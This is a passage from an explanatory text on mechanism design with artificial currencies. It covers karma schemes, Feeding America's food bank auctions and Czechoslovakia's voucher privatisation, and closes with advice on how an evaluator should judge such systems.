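Zahedi and Freeman also ran simulations with 50 users over 500 rounds, based on demand in a Google computing cluster. They compared LendRecoup with two rules that favour whoever has received least so far, one of which is also called Karma although it involves no bidding. Under these two rules, about 36% of users did worse than they would have done alone. Under LendRecoup nobody did, and total use of the machines was the same. But LendRecoup was less equal relative to what users contributed, with the worst-off user getting 26% as much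 as the best-off, compared with about 40% under the other two rules.

### What happens to equality

When currency circulates, budgets differ on any given day, so the usual guarantee against envy fails. A commuter with 12 karma can outbid one with 6. But if everyone gets an equal share of the payments and nobody can build up an unlimited balance, people have almost the same amount to spend over many rounds and differ mainly in when they spend it. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* shows that in many such settings, the equilibrium maximizes the product of people's long-run average values, which is the same objective as in an equal-budget market.

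Currency that people earn by working provides a different kind of equality, in which each person receives as much as she gives. A couple who work nights cannot earn scrip as easily as a couple who are free every evening. By the formula for R, someone who can earn only half as often as she needs help gets about half the help she wants. This may be fair if she earns little because she dislikes babysitting, but Dworkin would have objected if the reason was a disability.

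### Setting the supply, the shares and the limits

If prices are fixed, the designer should start with a modest amount of currency per person and increase it slowly. The supply is too small if many people can't afford to make requests, and too large if people who can pay find no volunteers. She should stop well short of the critical balance, because a few fake accounts or new altruists can lower it. When membership changes, she can adjust the price instead of the supply, since doubling the price has the same effect as halving everyone's balance. Kash and colleagues note that freely moving prices would prevent crashes, but could lead to speculation and would complicate each transaction.

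If people bid, the total supply matters much less, but the designer has to decide how to divide the payments among them. Equal shares suit people with equal claims. *Sustainable Heating with Karma* (2026), a simulation of apartments that bid for heat, uses unequal shares because a north-facing apartment may always need more heat. To charge residents for their habits but not for their apartment's position, it sets the shares so that each apartment would receive as much karma as it paid on average if all residents chose the same temperatures and opened their windows equally often.

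Sharing payments equally among accounts also rewards anyone who opens a second one, so a karma scheme must verify identities. The theory assumes that participants do not already own what they bid for. *Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy* (2026), which studies airlines that trade slots they already hold, points out that guarantees for ordinary karma schemes do not carry over directly to this setting.

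A cap on balances limits how much currency inactive people can take out of circulation. In the experiment by Elokda and colleagues, each group had 180 karma and nobody could hold more than 18, so a dropout could tie up at most a tenth of the supply. Any further payments went to the others. But if the cap is too low, people can't save enough for rare emergencies.

The designer can also let balances go below zero. Kash and colleagues find that when some members pool their scrip, even outsiders usually benefit, because pool members run out less often and work less, which leaves others more chances to earn scrip. Loans could have a similar effect. But members might leave the scheme without repaying, so the designer should limit borrowing or ask for a deposit.

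## Judging systems that have run: food banks and voucher privatisation

American food banks have bid for donated food since 2005 in a market that combines several of the designs described above. They can save their currency, the currency that winners spend is shared among all of them, and smaller food banks can borrow. In the early 1990s, Czechoslovakia offered all its adults a similar currency to spend on company shares in a short series of sales. In both cases, a designer would want to know how much each participant got to spend, how prices formed, who gained and how reliable the evidence is.

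### The queue before the auctions

Feeding America is a charity that collects surplus food from manufacturers and shops for more than 200 regional food banks. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the queue it used until 2005. A food bank's place depended on how much food it had already received relative to its *Goal Factor*, a measure of poverty in its area. The food bank at the front had four to six hours to accept or refuse a truckload. A refusal counted against it as if it had taken the food, because Feeding America needed to clear donors' warehouses quickly.

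The queue achieved its aim, since a food bank with 10% more need got about 10% more pounds of food. But it counted a pound of crisps the same as a pound of peanut butter. Feeding America also supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' stock and knew little about the rest, so it offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank when Idaho already had a warehouse full of them. Altmann adds in *Choice by Design* that Feeding America could offer a load to only about ten food banks before it had to go back to the donor.

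### How the food banks' market works

A committee of food bank directors, Feeding America staff and four University of Chicago academics, including Prendergast, spent more than a year designing a replacement. One director objected at the start, saying "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank," but he later became one of the market's keenest users.

The currency is called *shares*, and the main rules were as follows:

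- Each food bank starts with shares in proportion to its Goal Factor. At midnight, Feeding America returns the day's spending by the same formula. If bidders spend 10,000 shares in a day, a food bank with 1% of the total need gets 100 of them.
- Auctions take place twice every weekday. Bids are sealed, and the highest bidder pays her bid. Prendergast argued for a second-price auction, but the others thought "you pay what you bid" was clearer.
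- If nobody wants a load, food banks can bid down to −2,000 shares, which means that Feeding America pays them to collect it. Fresh produce is an exception, with a minimum price of zero.
- Food banks with a below-median Goal Factor can borrow without interest. They repay with at least half of the shares they get each night.
- If the supply of food grows by 5%, so does the supply of shares, to keep prices steady.

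Small food banks can also bid jointly for a truckload. Loans help them buy the most expensive loads. The September 2016 draft of Prendergast's *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* finds that loads bought on credit sold for 4.7 times as many shares per pound as others. By 2008, about 11% of winning bids used credit. But a small budget can still prevent a food bank from winning a load. Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025) describes a Missouri food bank that won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares but lost a load of baby formula that went for 40,000, more than its entire balance.

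### What the food banks bought

Between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Food banks already had plenty of produce from local donors, so more of it was worth little to them. The ratio depends on the method, and a regression in Prendergast's September draft that leaves out all negative prices puts it at 143 pounds. Low prices can also reflect a lack of rival bidders, since few food banks will drive far for lettuce when another load will soon be available nearby.

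These price differences let food banks choose between quality and quantity. Prendergast compares those that bought more than the average amount of expensive food with those that bought less. If both groups had saved equally, a typical food bank's purchases would have been:

| Million pounds a year | Cheaper food | More expensive food |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the same mix, as under the queue | 1.91 | 0.57 |
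| Food banks that favoured expensive food | 1.15 | 0.69 |
| Food banks that favoured cheap food | 2.30 | 0.51 |

At average prices, a pound of the expensive food cost nearly seven times as much as a pound of the cheaper food, so all three bundles cost about the same. Each group could have bought the other's bundle, as in an equal-budget market.

The group that favoured expensive food left more of its shares unspent, which lowered prices for everyone else. As a result, the other group got 66% more cheap food and 10% more expensive food than under the queue. Prendergast calls the two groups "food rich" and "food poor", but the labels are based on what the food banks bought, because nobody has records of what was on their shelves.

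Pounds of food now depend less on measured need. A food bank with 10% more need gets only about 4% more pounds, because larger food banks buy better food and save more shares. *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast 2022, final version) finds that small food banks got 72% more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. This gap doesn't show that the market was unfair to big cities, because their food banks had the shares to buy more and chose not to.

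### How much better off they were

Prendergast's 2022 paper estimates that reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year, and that shorter journeys saved another $16 million. Altmann used bids from 2014 to 2017 to simulate what would have happened under the queue. He found that replacing the queue with the market was as good as having 32.7% more food, and that on average about 88% of food banks were better off.

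Both estimates rely on models of what food banks wanted, and the results are sensitive to the details of those models. An earlier version of Altmann's paper put the gain at 17.1%. The market did better than the queue in all the estimates, but the size of the gain is too uncertain for a designer to rely on any one figure.

Altmann also attributes about 36% of the gain to letting food banks signal how much they wanted a load, and 48% to offering many loads at once instead of one after another. Under the queue, food banks accepted almost anything because they did not know when their next offer would come. A charity might therefore get part of the gain without currency by listing the day's loads together and letting food banks choose in turn.

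At least one sign of success has not lasted. The share of loads that sold for zero or less fell from 45% in 2005 and 2006 to 17% in the next five years, which Prendergast's drafts attribute partly to a more active market. The share was 34% in Altmann's later data, which leave out fresh produce.

### Did the market increase the supply of food?

Chicago Booth reports that Feeding America's supply rose by roughly 36% within seven months of the change. This is consistent with Prendergast's November 2016 draft of the same paper, which says the auctions had placed 192 million pounds of food by then, compared with about 140 million by that point in a normal year. That is an increase of 37%, or 36% if the difference is rounded to 50 million pounds. The true increase may be larger, because seven months of the old annual supply of 200 to 220 million pounds would be at most 128 million.

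Chicago Booth also says that annual supply rose from 220 million pounds to 340 million between 2006 and 2011. Those dates are misleading, because the lower figure is from before the auctions began. Supply jumped around the time they started and averaged 350 to 370 million pounds from 2006 to 2011, rather than climbing steadily over those years.

The timing suggests that the market caused at least some of the increase, since supply had been fairly constant before. A plausible explanation is that Feeding America could place food faster and so accepted donations it would once have refused. Food banks also auctioned about 12 million pounds of their own surplus food a year, which they could not do under the queue.

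But Hurricane Katrina struck eight weeks after the auctions began. *Food Industry Actively Participates in Katrina Relief* (Parsons 2005) reports that the charity had delivered 29 million pounds of relief supplies by 19 September, and Feeding America (2009) puts the total for the whole recovery at more than 83 million. It is unclear whether any of these supplies passed through the auctions. If they did, they could account for much of the early jump. Katrina may also have reduced supply, since Fox News reported that some food banks far from the storm were getting fewer donations. The hurricane cannot explain why supply was still high years later, but other changes in food donation might.

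Food that donors gave directly to particular food banks never entered the auctions, so it could serve as a comparison group. If these gifts stayed level while auctioned food rose by 50%, the case for the market would be stronger. If they fell by as many pounds as auctioned food rose, donors had probably just moved their gifts to the auctions. Prendergast acknowledges that some of the extra food would have reached charities anyway, and that the figures ignore its quality.

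The total also depends on what Feeding America chooses to auction. Feeding America (2024) reports that the system distributed only 136 million pounds of food in 2021. One reason, according to Altmann, is that Feeding America stopped auctioning fresh produce in about 2015. That food was not lost, so neither the fall in the total nor its earlier rise proves how well the system worked.

### Czechoslovakia's vouchers

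Czechoslovakia's government wanted to distribute state-owned firms fairly among its citizens and to find out what the firms were worth so that people could trade the shares afterwards. Cole and colleagues report that each citizen could buy 1,000 voucher points for 1,000 crowns, about $35 or a fifth of an average month's pay. Citizens used the points to buy shares in 1,491 firms, and over 90% of those eligible took part. Everyone who paid the fee got the same budget, regardless of need.

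The first wave of sales had five bidding rounds in 1992. Officials announced prices in points, and people ordered shares at those prices. If there were too few orders for a firm, officials filled them and lowered the price of the remaining shares. If there were far too many, they sold nothing and raised the price for the next round. This resembles Walras's trial and error, except that some shares were sold before prices had settled. (The Strong Demand Matching mechanism, by contrast, hands out goods only at its final prices.)

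Few people could judge 1,491 firms, so the rules let them hand their points to investment funds, which bid on their behalf and gave them fund shares in return. Interest in the scheme was modest until the funds began to advertise. The best known, Harvard Capital and Consulting (unconnected to the university), promised that after a year it would pay people at least ten times what their vouchers had cost. The funds ended up with most of the points.

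Ownership therefore became much more concentrated than one would expect from equal budgets. Funds gained control of many firms, and several of the biggest funds were run by banks in which the state still held large stakes. Small investors had little power over the managers, some of whom stripped firms of their assets, a practice that Czechs called "tunnelling".

High participation is weak evidence that the scheme was fair, because a tenfold return would attract people to almost any scheme. The firms' later performance is also hard to interpret, because they were adjusting to free prices and the loss of Soviet-bloc trade while their owners changed, and the country split in two in 1993.

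### What happens when people can resell the goods

Suppose Ann and Ben each have 100 tokens to bid for shares in two firms. All the shares in one firm can be resold for 80 crowns, and all those in the other for 20. Ann's and Ben's own tastes no longer matter because they can sell any shares they don't want, so both value the shares at their resale prices. Each gets shares worth 50 crowns, which makes a token worth half a crown. If a fund offers Ann 40 crowns for her 100 tokens, she may accept because she needs the cash, and the fund makes 10 crowns.

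Voucher points, like any other artificial currency, were worthless once the sale was over. Until then, their value in crowns depended on what people expected the shares to fetch, and Harvard's promise implied ten crowns per point. When points have a cash value, wealth regains the influence that equal budgets are meant to remove, because people with money can buy out those without it, either before the auction or soon after.

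Resale also removes the usual reason for holding an auction. Ann and Ben do no better than if they had split both firms equally, so the government could have given every citizen the same small stake in all 1,491 firms. The auction produced prices, but it also rewarded people who were better at predicting them.

Food banks give their food away and cannot sell shares for dollars, so one that needs cereal and one that needs carrots can both gain. Food banks can also learn from their mistakes, because more than a million pounds of food arrive every day. A rich food bank could still turn dollars into shares by buying food and auctioning it, but Feeding America taxes such sales at 10%, and they make up only a small part of the market.

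### What an evaluator should measure

Unspent balances are the easiest data to collect. Over six years, some food banks spent only about half as much of their budgets as others, and Feeding America stops giving shares to any food bank that has saved 200,000. A large balance may mean that a food bank already has enough food, but it may also mean that its staff don't know how to bid. The evaluator should check what is in its warehouse and how often it bids and loses. In a one-off sale like Czechoslovakia's, points left at the end are wasted.

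The spread of prices needs to be measured both between types of food and between similar loads on the same day. Large differences between types, such as cereal and produce, show that treating all pounds alike was a mistake. Large differences between similar loads suggest that bidders are guessing, unless distance or spoilage explains them. In a first-price auction, the gap between the two highest bids also shows how much the winner could have saved. This matters for Feeding America because a load attracts only about three bids on average, which leaves room for strategic bidding.

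To measure envy, an evaluator can show participants what others bought, without names, and ask whether they would swap. Budish and Kessler did something similar when they asked students to choose between schedules. If budgets are unequal, the evaluator should first scale each bundle to the participant's own budget. Otherwise the answers will only show that larger food banks get more food. For vouchers, the evaluator can compare what each person's 1,000 points were worth in crowns a year later, since everyone prefers more money to less.

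Averages can hide what happens to the least skilled bidders. Within seven months, 97% of food banks had won at least one load, but the smaller ones were slow to spend their shares during the first half-year. Feeding America offered to bid for anyone who found the auctions difficult and set up a complaints committee. By 2011, food banks had used the bidding service only to cover holidays, and the committee had never met. Prendergast takes this as a sign of satisfaction, though people who are struggling do not always complain. An evaluator should identify the bidders with the fewest staff and the least experience before the market opens, then compare what they get with what the old rule would have given them. For the vouchers, the evaluator should also compare what people got by choosing their own shares with what others got through a fund, after subtracting the fund's fees and anything its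 managers took.
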